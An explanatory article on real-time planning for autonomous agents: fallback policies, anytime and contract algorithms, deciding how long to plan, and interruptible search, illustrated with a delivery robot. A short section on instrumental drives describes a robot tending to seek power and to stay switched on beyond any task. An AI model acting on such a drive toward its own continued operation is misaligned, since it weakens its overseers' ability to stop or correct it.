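# What autonomous agents do when planning is cut short, and how to design the fallback

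## What it means for an agent to run out of time to plan

Real-time planning means choosing actions by looking ahead while the world keeps changing. An autonomous agent, such as a mobile robot or a game-playing program, repeatedly observes its surroundings, works out what to do, and acts. If it is still planning when an action is due, a fallback has to determine what it does.

A fallback can be designed deliberately, such as a braking routine, or it can be an unintended result of how the system's parts interact. For example, a motor may keep turning at the last speed it received when a plan is late, even though nobody chose that response.

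### A delivery robot

A hypothetical delivery robot carries parcels along pavements at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace. Its planner should produce a new plan every 0.5 s, and its brakes can slow it at 3.75 m/s². The robot covers 0.75 m between one plan and the next. Stopping from full speed takes 1.5 / 3.75 = 0.4 s, during which it rolls 1.5² / (2 × 3.75) = 0.3 m.

Now suppose the planner is late once, and the robot starts braking only when the 0.5 s are up. Even if the brakes respond at once, the robot stops 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.05 m beyond where it was when that round of planning began. It would therefore hit a suitcase that was one metre ahead at the start of the round. If it had braked at the start of the round, it would have stopped 0.7 m short of the suitcase.

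### Policies, values and search

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Researchers in that field usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly more general form, in which the policy gives each action a probability.

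The agent aims for a high return, which is the reward it accumulates over all future steps. A value function estimates the return the agent can expect from a given state. An action-value function estimates the return from a state together with the action the agent is about to take. *Microsecond-Latency Feedback at a Particle Accelerator by Online Reinforcement Learning on Hardware* (2024) gives a compact account of the distinction. For the delivery robot, being outside the depot with a full battery has a much higher value than being at the far end of a cul-de-sac with a nearly empty one. The robot can learn these values beforehand and look them up in an instant. Values stored this way are called cached values, and they reflect the conditions under which the robot learned them.

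In planning by search, the agent instead uses a model of how the world responds to its actions to try out sequences of actions before committing to any of them. The number of possible sequences grows very fast with their length. Five steering choices at each of ten steps give 5¹⁰ sequences, or nearly ten million. A practical search therefore looks ahead only to some horizon, estimates the value of the states there, and picks the first action of the most promising sequence.

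How much slower planning is than applying a policy directly depends on the system. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for agents that play real-time versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake. The policy network proposes an action in roughly two milliseconds. The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. Its smallest budget, 32 simulations, takes about 110 milliseconds on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, which is some fifty times slower than the policy network. More simulations produced better play in the paper's tests.

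### A world that waits and a world that moves on

Reinforcement learning usually lets an agent take as long as it needs to choose an action, like a chess player without a clock. Common software libraries accept an action and immediately return the new state, as *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* (2018) points out, and nothing happens between calls. In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Ramstedt and Pal (2019) object that researchers often apply the Markov decision process as if the environment could not change while the agent selects an action. That assumption holds in a simulator, which can pause, but not on a pavement, where the surroundings keep changing while the agent plans.

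*Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot* (2018) divides the usual simulated cycle into six computational steps, only one of which advances the simulated world. On a real robot, time passes during all six, so the agent always works from slightly old information. If it chooses slowly, the action may no longer suit the situation, or the agent may already have reached an undesirable state from which it can make no further move.

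Researchers have modeled environments that keep changing while the agent plans in several ways. Ramstedt and Pal give the agent exactly one time step to select each action. In Muppidi and colleagues' model, the environment advances one frame at fixed intervals, whatever the agent is doing. At each frame, the environment applies the action the agent has submitted, or a fallback if there is none.

Riemer and colleagues add to the decision process a preset default behaviour that takes over at every step where the agent has no action ready. They remark that this default is only a useful description, and that one could equally say the world follows its own course whenever no action arrives. This matters for design because it means an agent has a fallback even if nobody programmed one.

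They also work out what the waiting can cost. Regret, in their sense, is the reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy, and they split it into a part due to learning, a part due to inaction (steps on which the default acts) and a part due to delay (actions that rest on an old state). Let τ_M be the time between steps of the environment and τ_θ the average time the agent needs to compute one action. If the agent computes one action at a time, the inaction regret per second grows, in the worst case, in proportion to

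(τ_θ − τ_M) / (τ_M τ_θ).

If the environment steps every 0.1 s and the agent needs 0.5 s per action, the expression equals 8. The environment takes ten steps a second, and the agent supplies actions for two of them, leaving the default to fill the other eight. Further learning does not reduce that number. However, this is the worst case, in which the default is a poor choice at every step, and a designer can improve the default.

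### Deadlines and the no-op

A deadline is the moment by which the agent must have sent an action to the world. The delivery robot has a deadline every 0.5 s. Other deadlines depend on events. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a stationary robot that must classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. A partition hides part of the belt, and objects appear from behind it at irregular intervals, so the time available per object varies. If the robot presses a button to divert an object, it can think almost until the last moment. If it has to reach out and grasp it, it must stop thinking earlier because the movement also takes time.

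A no-op is the action of sending no new command, which is not always the same as standing still. In the versions of Hex and Go that Muppidi and colleagues use, a no-op leaves the board as it was and uses up only time on the player's clock. If a delivery robot's motor controller holds the last speed setting, a no-op at full speed means the robot travels another 0.75 m before the next deadline. If the controller instead cuts the motors when it receives nothing, the robot coasts to a halt.

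### Anytime and contract algorithms

Whether a planner has an answer when time runs out depends on how it computes. An anytime algorithm can stop at any point and still return an answer, which tends to improve with running time. Dean and Boddy, who coined the term, also wanted a scheduler to be able to suspend and resume the algorithm with little overhead, and the answers to improve over time in a well-behaved way. For example, an anytime route planner might quickly find a roundabout path and then keep shortening it.

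A contract algorithm must be given its running time in advance, and it may return nothing useful if it has to stop earlier. For example, a route planner might choose how finely to divide the map based on the time available. If it is given 0.4 s, it selects a grid that it can finish in that time, so at 0.3 s it may still have no complete path. The distinction between contract and interruptible algorithms goes back to *Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991).

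Dean and Boddy describe an extreme case, one-shot improvement, in which a procedure's answer has no value until a fixed time has passed and a constant value after that. They expect such a procedure to do well when the time available hardly varies and few other events need the agent's attention, since the designer can then fit it to the typical case and leave a default reaction for the rare occasions when time runs short. When the time available varies a good deal, gradual improvement usually does better. How much better depends on the performance profile, which is the curve of answer quality against running time.

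An agent that uses an anytime algorithm still needs a fallback. The algorithm may take some time to produce its first answer, and an early answer may be unsafe, such as a path that clips a lamp post.

### What can act when the deadline passes

If the planner has not delivered, the next action can come from one of six sources:

- **Nothing:** the agent sends no new command, and the machine carries on with whatever it was already doing.
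- **The last command:** the agent sends its previous command again, so that a robot in the middle of a left turn keeps turning left.
- **The rest of the old plan:** the agent takes the next step of the last plan it completed, which rests on an older view of the street.
- **The best answer so far:** the agent interrupts an anytime algorithm and uses the answer it has reached.
- **A reflex policy:** a fast learned policy picks an action from the current situation without any search.
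- **A backup policy:** a simple controller, which engineers have checked in advance, brings the machine to a safe set of states and keeps it there.

A default action is a fallback the designer fixed in advance, such as doing nothing, repeating the last command or braking. A safe state is one the machine can stay in without new decisions or unacceptable harm. For the delivery robot, that might be standing still at the edge of the pavement, but probably not in the middle of a crossing. Some designs include a proof that a safe stop is always available before the current plan runs out.

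The sources differ most in how much they use current information. If a child steps in front of the delivery robot just after a plan was due, the robot won't respond to the child if it repeats the last command or follows the old plan. A reflex policy receives the new camera image, but it may respond badly to a scene unlike those in its training.

They also differ in what has to exist beforehand. An agent can follow the rest of an old plan only if its planner produces more than one step at a time. *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution* contrasts the search algorithm RTA*, which commits to a single action and then searches again, with later algorithms that commit to the whole path to the edge of the region they have searched.

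Many systems combine several sources of actions. In Muppidi and colleagues' system, a reflex policy supplies an action for every frame while a search runs in the background. The search takes those actions into account when it predicts the state in which its own action will take effect.

### Instrumental drives and the charger

An instrumental drive is a tendency to seek something, such as energy, computing time or continued operation, because it helps with many goals. Suppose the delivery robot has a charger at its depot and has to take a parcel to the library on Monday and another to the hospital on Tuesday. The routes have little in common, but a full battery helps with both and would help with almost any other job. So does staying switched on, because the robot can't make deliveries when it is off.

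The word "drive" describes a pattern in what the machine does and implies no wish or feeling. The robot has a drive if it tends to head for the charger whatever its current job. If it goes to recharge because the planner works out that today's route needs more energy than the battery holds, that is an ordinary step in a plan. A drive might develop because high cached values have built up around the depot over many different deliveries. A reflex policy trained on those values could then turn the robot towards the depot each time the planner is late, even though no plan calls for it.

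Energy appears early in this literature. In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Horvitz imagines a crate-stacking robot that chooses its next goals by weighing its distance from electrical power and oil against the position of the crates, how fast it can form a new plan, and its distance from other robots. A fallback has no time to weigh these factors, so any preference for staying near power is built in before it takes over.

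### Origins

The study of planning under time pressure took shape in the late 1980s. Horvitz, then at Stanford, was working on decision support for medicine, where a complete probabilistic analysis could take too long to help the patient. He complained that computer scientists treated unfinished results as worthless, even though a partly sorted file, for example, may be useful. He called for flexible computation, whose value rises steadily with the resources spent on it and falls gradually when they run short. He added that general default policies may be worth more than a computed result under severe time pressure, and that a system could use its idle time to prepare answers for urgent cases.

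Dean and Boddy, at Brown University, introduced the term "anytime algorithm" and a framework for planning with predicted events and limited thinking time. A year later, they applied it to path planning for a mobile robot in *Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems*.

Meanwhile Richard Korf, at the University of California, Los Angeles, was changing the search algorithms themselves. Korf (1987) observed in *Real-Time Heuristic Search* that existing algorithms could not commit to a first move until they had found an entire solution. Programs for two-player games had always had to move before then, so he borrowed their method of searching to a limited depth, making one move, and searching again. He called the resulting algorithm RTA*, and later researchers usually cite his 1990 article for it.

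In a 1988 follow-up on sliding-tile puzzles, Korf measured how much acting early lengthened solutions. On the Fifteen Puzzle, searching 22 moves deep before every move produced solutions averaging 106 moves, twice the optimal 53. He also proved that RTA* eventually reaches the goal in any finite problem where every state still has a route to it. The guarantee does not hold where one-way steps, such as a robot rolling off a kerb, can lead into dead ends.

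In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald brought thinking and acting under a single rule by treating a computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the decision minus the loss from the time it takes. The agent starts with a "current default action", according to the readers' notes at CogSci Summaries, and further computation refines it. Horvitz had likewise measured the value of computing as an addition to that of the agent's best default action, and Dean and Boddy had given a "null reaction" a utility of zero. Zero suits a conveyor belt, where an object that nobody sorts travels on. For a robot moving at 1.5 m/s towards a suitcase, the null reaction can be the worst option, and the value of another tenth of a second of thought then depends on what the robot does in the meantime.

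## Deciding how long to plan

To set a planning time, a designer has to estimate how quickly the planner's answers improve and how much each moment of delay costs.

### Performance profiles

For the first estimate, the designer needs the planner's performance profile, a curve of answer quality against running time. Mouaddib and Zilberstein point out in *Knowledge-Based Anytime Computation* that an anytime algorithm's flexibility is hard to use without this profile.

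Muppidi and colleagues measured a profile for the search program that plays their timed version of Go. They had players with different search budgets compete, and computed each player's average score against the others, where 0.5 means an even match. The score was 0.314 with 16 simulations per move, 0.506 with 32, 0.704 with 64 and 0.782 with 96. The profile has diminishing returns, since each extra simulation between 64 and 96 added only about a fifth as much to the score as each one between 16 and 32.

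For a planner that improves its result in a single step, a profile can instead give the probability that the planner has finished by a certain time. In *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire*, Shperberg, Coles and colleagues expect this probability to stay near zero for a startup period, then rise quickly, then rise more slowly.

A profile describes typical behaviour, and a particular run may go better or worse, so an agent can check its progress while it plans. *Monitoring the progress of anytime problem-solving* (1996) describes a technique that accounts for how much the algorithm's performance varies, how well the monitor can judge the current answer, and the overhead of monitoring.

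### The value of computation

An agent can decide when to stop planning by using Russell and Wefald's value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the decision minus the loss from delay. If planning has diminishing returns, the agent should continue as long as this value is positive for the next moment of planning.

Suppose that the delivery robot's plan has a quality of 100(1 − e^(−t)) points after t seconds of planning, and that each second of delay costs 20 points. The net benefit is

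100(1 − e^(−t)) − 20t.

Quality rises at 100e^(−t) points per second, so the gain matches the loss from delay when e^(−t) = 1/5, which is at t = ln 5, or about 1.61 s. The plan is then worth 80 points and the delay has subtracted about 32, which leaves a net benefit of about 48. If delay subtracts 50 points per second, the robot should stop planning at ln 2, or about 0.69 s, with a net benefit of about 15. At 100 points per second or more, it should not plan at all.

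If the robot also has a hard deadline at 0.5 s, it should use the whole half-second, minus the time it needs to send the command. At 0.5 s, the plan has reached 39 points and is still improving at 61 points per second, which is more than either delay penalty. With a penalty of 20 points per second, the deadline lowers the net benefit from 48 to 29. With a penalty of 50 points per second, it lowers the net benefit by only about one point, because the best stopping time was already close to the deadline. If the robot ignored the deadline and planned for the full 1.61 s, it would miss three deadlines and roll 2.4 m under the control of its fallback.

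The stopping rule fails for a planner that takes time to produce its first plan. Suppose a planner returns nothing for 0.8 s and then a plan worth 80 points. The first tenth of a second gains nothing, so the rule would stop the planner immediately, although running it for 0.8 s yields 64 points after subtracting 16 for the delay. The designer has to compare the net value of complete runs instead. With a deadline at 0.5 s, this planner would return nothing in time, so the robot should go straight to its fallback.

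Assuming that every second of delay does equal harm is also a simplification. With the suitcase one metre ahead, the delivery robot has 0.47 s before it must brake. Planning does almost no harm before then but may cause a collision afterward, so the real deadline is 0.47 s, slightly before the scheduled 0.5 s. Once the robot has stopped at the edge of the pavement, further planning only delays the parcel. The gain from planning depends on which answer the search returns when interrupted.

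### The cost of deciding how long to think

So far, we have assumed that the robot takes no time to work out when to stop planning. In practice, estimating the value of more planning takes time, and the world changes while the agent does it. An agent could also try to decide how long to spend on that estimate, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on without ever acting.

*Deliberation Scheduling for Planning in Real-Time* (Musliner, Goldman and Krebsbach, 2005) addresses this problem in software for a simulated unmanned aircraft. The aircraft flies a mission in phases, such as approach, attack and return, and needs a custom controller for the threats and goals of each phase. A program can build these controllers in flight, but its running time varies widely. A higher-level planner therefore decides which controller the program should work on next. The planner can also make the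 problem easier, for example by having the program find a way to evade two missile sites rather than suppress them.

Musliner and colleagues found that complete versions of this scheduling problem were intractable and some involved an infinite regress. They settled for a greedy rule, which picks the computation with the greatest immediate expected benefit. In a simplified model they could also solve exactly, the greedy rule gave good results for little computation, and discounting later benefits prevented some of its poor choices. Such a rule can still miss a less important task that has to start early because its result is useful only for a short time.

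An agent can also use less computation to decide how long to plan if it does most of the learning before it starts work. Muppidi and colleagues train a small neural network, the gating policy, to choose a planning time in a single pass, which they say takes orders of magnitude less computation than a search.

### A learned gate for tree search

In the real-time versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, one frame lasts about as long as the smallest search, which runs 32 simulations, so the games run at about nine frames per second on an H100. At each decision, the gate chooses a budget k of one to four frames. The reflex policy acts for the first k − 1 frames, and the agent plays the move chosen by the search on the last frame. With k = 4, the agent makes three reflex moves and then a move based on 128 simulations, about 444 milliseconds after the search began.

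Every frame receives 32 simulations on average, whichever budget the gate picks, so the gate and the fixed budgets use the same amount of computing per frame and differ only in when the results arrive.

Muppidi and colleagues first trained a planner in the style of AlphaZero, in which a neural network guides the tree search, and then froze it. They trained the gate on top of it by reinforcement learning, using only the reward from the game. They added no separate penalty for thinking, because delay already lowers the score when a ghost gets closer or a piece falls further. They discounted future rewards by the number of frames that pass, so the values of short and long budgets are comparable.

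The gate receives the game screen or board, internal features of the planner's network, and the planner's estimate of the position's value. The internal features matter most. Replacing them with zeros lowered the Tetris score from 44.0 to 33.2, while removing the value estimate did not change it.

In the other two games, Speed Hex and Speed Go, each simulation uses one tick of the player's clock, and the gate chooses among four simulation counts. In the main tests, if a player's clock runs out, the reflex policy takes over and the game continues. The researchers averaged results over 100 episodes and, in the clock games, also over five clock settings from 300 to 4,100 ticks.

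| Game | Gate's score | Best fixed budget | Simulations in that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2370 | 2149 | 96 |
| Tetris | 45.6 | 27.6 | 96 |
| Snake | 16.54 | 14.91 | 32 |
| Speed Hex | 0.58 | 0.43 | 128 |
| Speed Go | 0.59 | 0.51 | 64 |

The gate also beat hand-written rules for managing the clock, the best of which scored 0.46 in Speed Hex and 0.50 in Speed Go.

The gain is 65% in Tetris and 10 to 11% in Pac-Man and Snake, where it looks less reliable. In the baseline runs for the test with zeroed inputs, the intact gate scored 2246 in Pac-Man and 15.18 in Snake. If those runs used the same settings, the gate's advantage over the best fixed budget shrinks to about 4% in Pac-Man and 2% in Snake, but remains close to 60% in Tetris.

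The gate's learned behavior fits the idea of weighing the gain from planning against the harm from delay. In Tetris, it reacts at once when the board is nearly empty, since almost any placement will do, and often plans for four frames when the stack is high. In Snake, it mostly reacts, but the share of three-frame plans rises from 3.2% to 13.5% just after the snake eats and grows. In Pac-Man, it reacts when a ghost is close and plans longest when the ghosts are far away, contrary to a caption in the paper that describes the gate as planning deeply when the state is dangerous. Although a nearby ghost makes a good move more important, it also makes a late move more dangerous.

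Another experiment in Speed Hex shows how the fallback affects the best planning time. When the reflex policy takes over after the clock runs out, the largest budget, 128 simulations, is the best fixed choice. In a stricter version, a player that runs out of time loses immediately. Players that searched heavily often lost this way, and the gate averaged 0.893 against the player with a fixed budget of 128. Muppidi and colleagues consider this version easier because the gate can win largely by conserving time. A planning budget tuned with one fallback may therefore be wrong for another.

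### What happened on real hardware

During training, the simulated world pauses while the search computes, then advances by the agreed number of frames. To check that this matches real delays, Muppidi and colleagues ran the game on one graphics processor and the search on another. The first processor kept the game moving with reflex actions and applied each search result on the next frame after it arrived. They tested three games on three types of processor at five frame rates (45 combinations) without retraining the gate.

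At nine frames per second, scores stayed close to those in simulation. On the H100, the fastest GPU tested, the search missed 0.014% of its deadlines in Tetris at every frame rate. The older A40 missed 0.046% in Tetris at eight frames per second but 50.7% at twelve. At eight frames per second, 95% of the A40's searches finished with at least 162 milliseconds to spare, but at twelve that margin fell slightly below zero. A modest increase in frame rate can therefore make a reliable planner miss half its deadlines.

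Pac-Man was more sensitive. At twelve frames per second, the search missed 3.9% of deadlines on the H100, 13.1% on the A40 and 30.4% on the A100, an intermediate type. Yet 95% of searches on the A100 finished before the deadline for a four-frame plan. The researchers attribute the misses to the slowest few searches, but the slowest 5% cannot alone explain a 30% miss rate. Some misses may come from shorter budgets, which have earlier deadlines. A designer should measure lateness separately for each budget.

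Scores generally fell less than expected from the miss rates, probably in part because the reflex policy still responds to the current frame when a search is late.

The researchers state three limits. The search needs a perfect simulator, because it must predict the reflex moves and their consequences before evaluating its own move. Results depend heavily on which frozen planner the gate is built on, and nobody has yet trained the two together in this setting. Finally, they chose the small set of budgets by hand for each game.

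### Planning when actions expire

A delivery robot might be able to cross a river by ferry or by bridge, but the ferry plan is only useful if the robot completes it before the ferry leaves. Each unfinished plan therefore has its own deadline, and the robot has to divide its planning time among them.

Shperberg and colleagues describe two unfinished plans that each need five more minutes of computation. If both expire in six minutes, a planner that splits its time equally gives each three minutes and completes neither. The planner should instead spend the time on one of them.

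This problem can be modeled as a set of computations that share one processor. For each computation, the agent knows the probability that it will have finished after any given amount of computing time, and the probability that its deadline will have passed by any given moment. The agent may learn the exact deadline only when the plan is complete, since the last action added might depend on a timetable. The agent tries to maximize the probability that at least one computation finishes before its deadline.

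Finding the best schedule is NP-hard even when the agent knows all the deadlines, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Shperberg and colleagues therefore propose a greedy rule, which gives the next slice of time to the computation with the highest score:

α / (expected deadline) − ln(1 − f) / e.

Here f is the probability of a timely plan if the computation starts now and runs for e units of time. The agent chooses e to maximize the second term, which avoids dismissing a plan merely because it needs some startup time. The constant α sets how much extra weight an early deadline receives. The formula uses a logarithm because the agent fails only if all the plans fail, and the probabilities of independent failures multiply.

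Suppose a ferry plan has a 60% chance of being ready in 2 s and a bridge plan has an 80% chance of being ready in 5 s. With α set to zero, the ferry plan scores −ln(0.4)/2 = 0.46 and the bridge plan scores −ln(0.2)/5 = 0.32, so the robot should work on the ferry plan first.

In tests with between 2 and 100 computations, the greedy rule found a timely plan in 77% of runs on average, compared with 52% for always working on the most promising plan and 36% for taking turns. In the six small settings that the researchers could also solve exactly, the greedy rule came within seven percentage points of the optimum. The best results came with α at zero, which removes the separate bonus for early deadlines, though deadlines still affected the choice through f.

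No test used the rule inside a working planner, which would have to estimate all these probabilities while searching. The rule was also slower than the simpler ones, although its reported times cover hundreds of decisions.

### Acting before the plan is complete

An agent that cannot finish any plan before it has to leave can start on the first few actions and plan the rest on the way, as Korf's RTA* does after every search. In *Metareasoning for Interleaved Planning and Execution*, Elboher, Shperberg and colleagues (2021) let the agent choose when to start acting.

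Their example is a traveller who must reach an airport terminal within 30 minutes. A train leaves in six minutes and takes 22, but there is a 20% chance that it stops at the wrong terminal, which would make the traveller late. Completing the train plan takes seven minutes of thought. A taxi takes 20 minutes, plus either one or ten minutes to pay, and completing the taxi plan takes either one or eight minutes, with equal probability in each case. Calling the taxi and riding the lift down to the street take two minutes each, and there is no phone reception in the lift.

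The best policy is to think about the taxi for one minute. With probability 0.25, the taxi plan is then complete and payment turns out to be quick, so the traveller calls the taxi and arrives on time. Otherwise the traveller gets into the lift, catches the train and finishes the train plan on board, which succeeds with probability 0.8. The total probability of success is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85. If the traveller had to complete a plan before moving, the train would always have left, and the probability of success would be only 0.25.

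When an agent starts acting before it has finished planning, each action rules out the plans that begin differently, and the agent may be unable to reverse it. Elboher and colleagues prove that if the agent knows when each plan must be ready, it can delay every action until the last moment that keeps the plan on time, without reducing its chance of success. An agent can also choose a slower action to give itself more time to think.

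They tested the approach on sliding-tile puzzles, with deadlines so tight that the moves alone would take at least three quarters of the available time. With 50 partial solutions to choose from, a scheduler that only planned succeeded with probability 0.18. The same scheduler succeeded with probability 0.78 when it could make a move whenever waiting would have made its chosen plan late.

### Deciding between another search step and an action

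A planner that can act before it finishes planning must repeatedly decide whether to keep searching or take an action. An action can look attractive only because the planner has not yet examined what follows it. In *Concurrent Planning and Execution Using Dispatch-Dependent Values*, Coles, Karpas and colleagues call such actions "poisoned chalices" because taking one may make the goal unreachable.

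Their planner keeps two queues of situations to examine next. It orders one by how close each situation seems to the goal, and the other by the estimated probability of missing the deadline, assuming the agent has already carried out the actions leading to that situation. It alternates between the queues to make progress towards a complete plan while also investigating the actions it may soon have to take. It sends an action only if doing so lowers the estimated probability of failure by more than a set threshold, compared with searching further.

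Coles and colleagues tested the planner on 100 simulated factory scenarios in which robots fill orders with deadlines. They used one, two or three robots and eight planning speeds, from 10 to 1,000 search steps per second, making 800 runs for each number of robots.

| Robots | Solved when waiting for a complete plan | Solved by the previous early-acting planner | Solved with two queues |
|---|---|---|---|
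| 1 | 591 | 588 | 602 |
| 2 | 108 | 259 | 267 |
| 3 | 25 | 99 | 117 |

The comparison favours the older planners because their totals use the best settings for each speed, while the two-queue planner keeps one setting per row. Acting early clearly helps with two or three robots, but with three, even the best method solves only about 15% of runs.

With one robot, the choice matters much less overall, and acting early can do harm. At 50 search steps per second, the planner that waited solved 85 scenarios, while the planner with two queues solved at most 31. The 85 is odd, because the same planner solved only 74 at twice that speed. Still, a designer should test whether acting early is worth the options it rules out before allowing it.

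### Replacing a planner that would be late

An agent with several planners can also rule out the ones that are too slow before it starts. In *Strategic Evaluation of Planning Strategies for LLM Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) tested such a deadline gate in a simulated electricity network. A controller asks 40 customers to use less electricity when the network nears its limits. It can plan once, revise its plan step by step, divide the problem by area, or search through alternative plans. A language model advises on which method to use, and ordinary code does the planning.

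The gate compares the fixed running time assigned to the preferred planner with the deadline for each planning step. If the planner would be late, the gate substitutes a faster one. Without the gate, the controller chose to divide the problem by area and made nine late planning decisions per episode at deadlines of both 2 s and 4 s. Its planning time totaled 51.03 s per episode.

At the 2 s deadline, the gate switched to step-by-step revision, which took 13.33 s in total and was never late. At 4 s, it switched to a search through only two alternatives, which took 2.75 s and was also never late. At 8 s and 30 s, the gate did not need to intervene.

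The substitutes also did better at keeping the network within its limits. They averaged 1485 and 1258 on a measure that combines overload, low voltage and unnecessary cuts in consumption, where lower is better. However, the planner they replaced had the worst average of the four, 2388, in a separate comparison without the gate, so the result does not show that a planner that needs less computation is generally as good as the one it replaces.

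De Curtò and de Zarzà compared ways of choosing a planner across 144 scenarios, measuring how much worse each choice was than the best planner for that scenario. A learned selector that had to discover from examples which planners would be late was 90.7 points worse on average. Removing the late planners first reduced the gap to 29.0. A simple rule got most of the benefit without any learning. It used search if search's assigned 5.5 s fitted the deadline and step-by-step revision otherwise, and its average gap was 28.7. In Muppidi and colleagues' games, by contrast, learning when to plan did better than any fixed budget, and the useful signals came from the position on the board.

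The gate made no late decisions, but this result depends on running times that de Curtò and de Zarzà chose themselves, which exclude the language model's response time. When they measured response times on a shared server, the model used in the experiment took a median of 2.46 s, and one response in twenty took 23.68 s or longer. With a 2 s deadline, the median response alone would make the decision late. They recommend that a live system use the probability of finishing on time instead of a single fixed estimate. A planner that passes such a test will still occasionally be late, so the agent will need a fallback.

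## Making a search return a usable action when interrupted

When a deadline interrupts a search, the agent can only use what the search has found so far. That may be a complete path that is longer than necessary, a path that stops partway to the goal, or a set of partly tested moves.

### A* with an inflated heuristic

A* is a standard algorithm for finding the lowest-cost path through a network of states. For each state s, it stores g(s), the cost of the best path found so far from the start, and h(s), a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. It repeatedly expands the state with the lowest g(s) + h(s) by examining every state reachable from it in one step. If the heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost, the path A* returns is optimal. If A* is interrupted before it finishes, it may have no path to return.

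Multiplying the heuristic by a factor ε greater than 1 gives more priority to states that seem close to the goal. The search then usually finds a path after far fewer expansions, and that path is at most ε times as long as the shortest one.

Suppose the delivery robot can reach the library via the market, the school or the canal. The table gives the times in minutes and each corner's priority g + εh for three values of ε. The search expands the corner with the lowest number first.

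| Corner | Time from depot (g) | Estimated time to library (h) | True time to library | Priority at ε = 2.5 | At ε = 1.5 | At ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 2 | 2 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| School | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8 |
| Canal | 1 | 6 | 7 | 16 | 10 | 7 |

With ε = 2.5, the search expands the depot and then the market, and finds a 12-minute route. The school and the canal have priorities above 12, so the search stops. The quickest route, by the canal, takes 8 minutes.

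### Anytime Repairing A*

A planner could repeat this search with smaller and smaller values of ε until time ran out, but each search would redo most of the previous one. Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun, in *ARA* (2003), avoid this by keeping the costs and the list of waiting states from one pass to the next. Their algorithm, Anytime Repairing A*, or ARA*, finds the robot's route in three passes:

1. **ε = 2.5:** the search expands the depot and the market, and stores the 12-minute route.
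2. **ε = 1.5:** it recalculates the priorities of the waiting corners. The school's priority is now 9.5, which is below 12, so it expands the school and finds a 9-minute route. The canal's priority is 10, so the pass ends.
3. **ε = 1:** the canal's priority falls to 7. The search expands it and finds the 8-minute route, which is optimal.

ARA* makes four expansions in all, while three separate searches would make eight. It expands each state at most once per pass. If it finds a better path to a state it has already expanded in that pass, it puts the state on a separate list and returns to it in the next pass.

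If the deadline falls during the third pass, the robot takes the 9-minute route from the second. That route takes at most 1.5 times as long as the fastest one, so no route can take less than 9 / 1.5 = 6 minutes. This limit holds because any route the search has not examined goes through a waiting corner with a priority of at least 9. The priority is the time travelled to that corner plus 1.5 times the estimated time remaining, so 1.5 times the route's total time must also be at least 9.

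ARA* can often give a tighter bound than ε. The lowest uninflated total among the waiting states is 7, at the canal, so the optimal route takes at least 7 minutes and the robot's 9-minute route is at most 9/7, or about 1.29, times as long. Both bounds assume the map is still correct, so they may not hold if a street has closed since the search began.

Likhachev and colleagues tested ARA* on a simulated robot arm with six joints and more than three billion possible states. The first pass, with ε = 3, took about 0.05 s, while a search for an optimal path ran out of memory. In a slightly simpler setting, ARA* took about 5.5 minutes to find an optimal path and ordinary A* took 5.3 minutes, so the ability to stop early added only about 4% to the running time. For an outdoor rover, ARA* found a path within 2.5 times the optimum after 0.6 s and an optimal one after 25 s.

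The guarantee can be weak on hard problems. After 90 s of planning for an arm with 20 joints, ARA* could only guarantee a path within 14.9 times the optimum.

ARA* also needs time to find its first path. Likhachev and colleagues note that the first pass takes bounded time because it expands each state at most once, but a bound of three billion expansions doesn't help a robot that must act within half a second. *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Doyle and colleagues, 2018) rules out ARA* for strict deadlines because its planning time has no tight bound.

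### Restarting a contract algorithm

A designer can make a contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly and doubling its time budget with each run. When interrupted, the agent uses the answer from the last run that finished. Russell and Zilberstein showed in 1991 that this method takes at most about four times as long as a single run with the right budget.

Let the budgets be b, 2b, 4b and so on. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run with budget 2ⁿb finishes. By then, the agent has spent almost

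b + 2b + … + 2ⁿb = (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)b.

The last completed run had a budget of 2ⁿ⁻¹b. Dividing the first quantity by this budget gives 4 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is always less than 4. So if longer runs give answers at least as good as shorter ones, an interruption at time T, after the first run has finished, leaves the agent with an answer at least as good as a single run of length T/4 would have produced.

Doubling the budget each time gives the lowest worst-case ratio of any constant growth factor. If each budget is r times the previous one, the worst-case ratio approaches r² / (r − 1), which is 4 at r = 2 and 4.5 at both r = 1.5 and r = 3.

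With a first budget of 0.05 s that doubles with each restart, the delivery robot finishes runs at 0.05, 0.15 and 0.35 s. At its 0.5 s deadline, it is partway through a 0.4 s run and has to use the answer from the 0.2 s run. Since the deadline is known in advance, it would be better to give the algorithm the whole half-second in a single run. Restarting makes more sense when the time available is unpredictable, as on Dean and Boddy's conveyor belt.

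### Acting before a complete path exists

If the search has not reached the goal by the deadline, the agent can still start along a partial path, as in RTA*. Korf also designed a learning version, LRTA*. For each possible action, LRTA* adds the action's cost to the estimated cost of reaching the goal from the resulting state, then chooses the action with the lowest total. It also stores an improved estimate for the state it is leaving, so that it does not get stuck in a loop.

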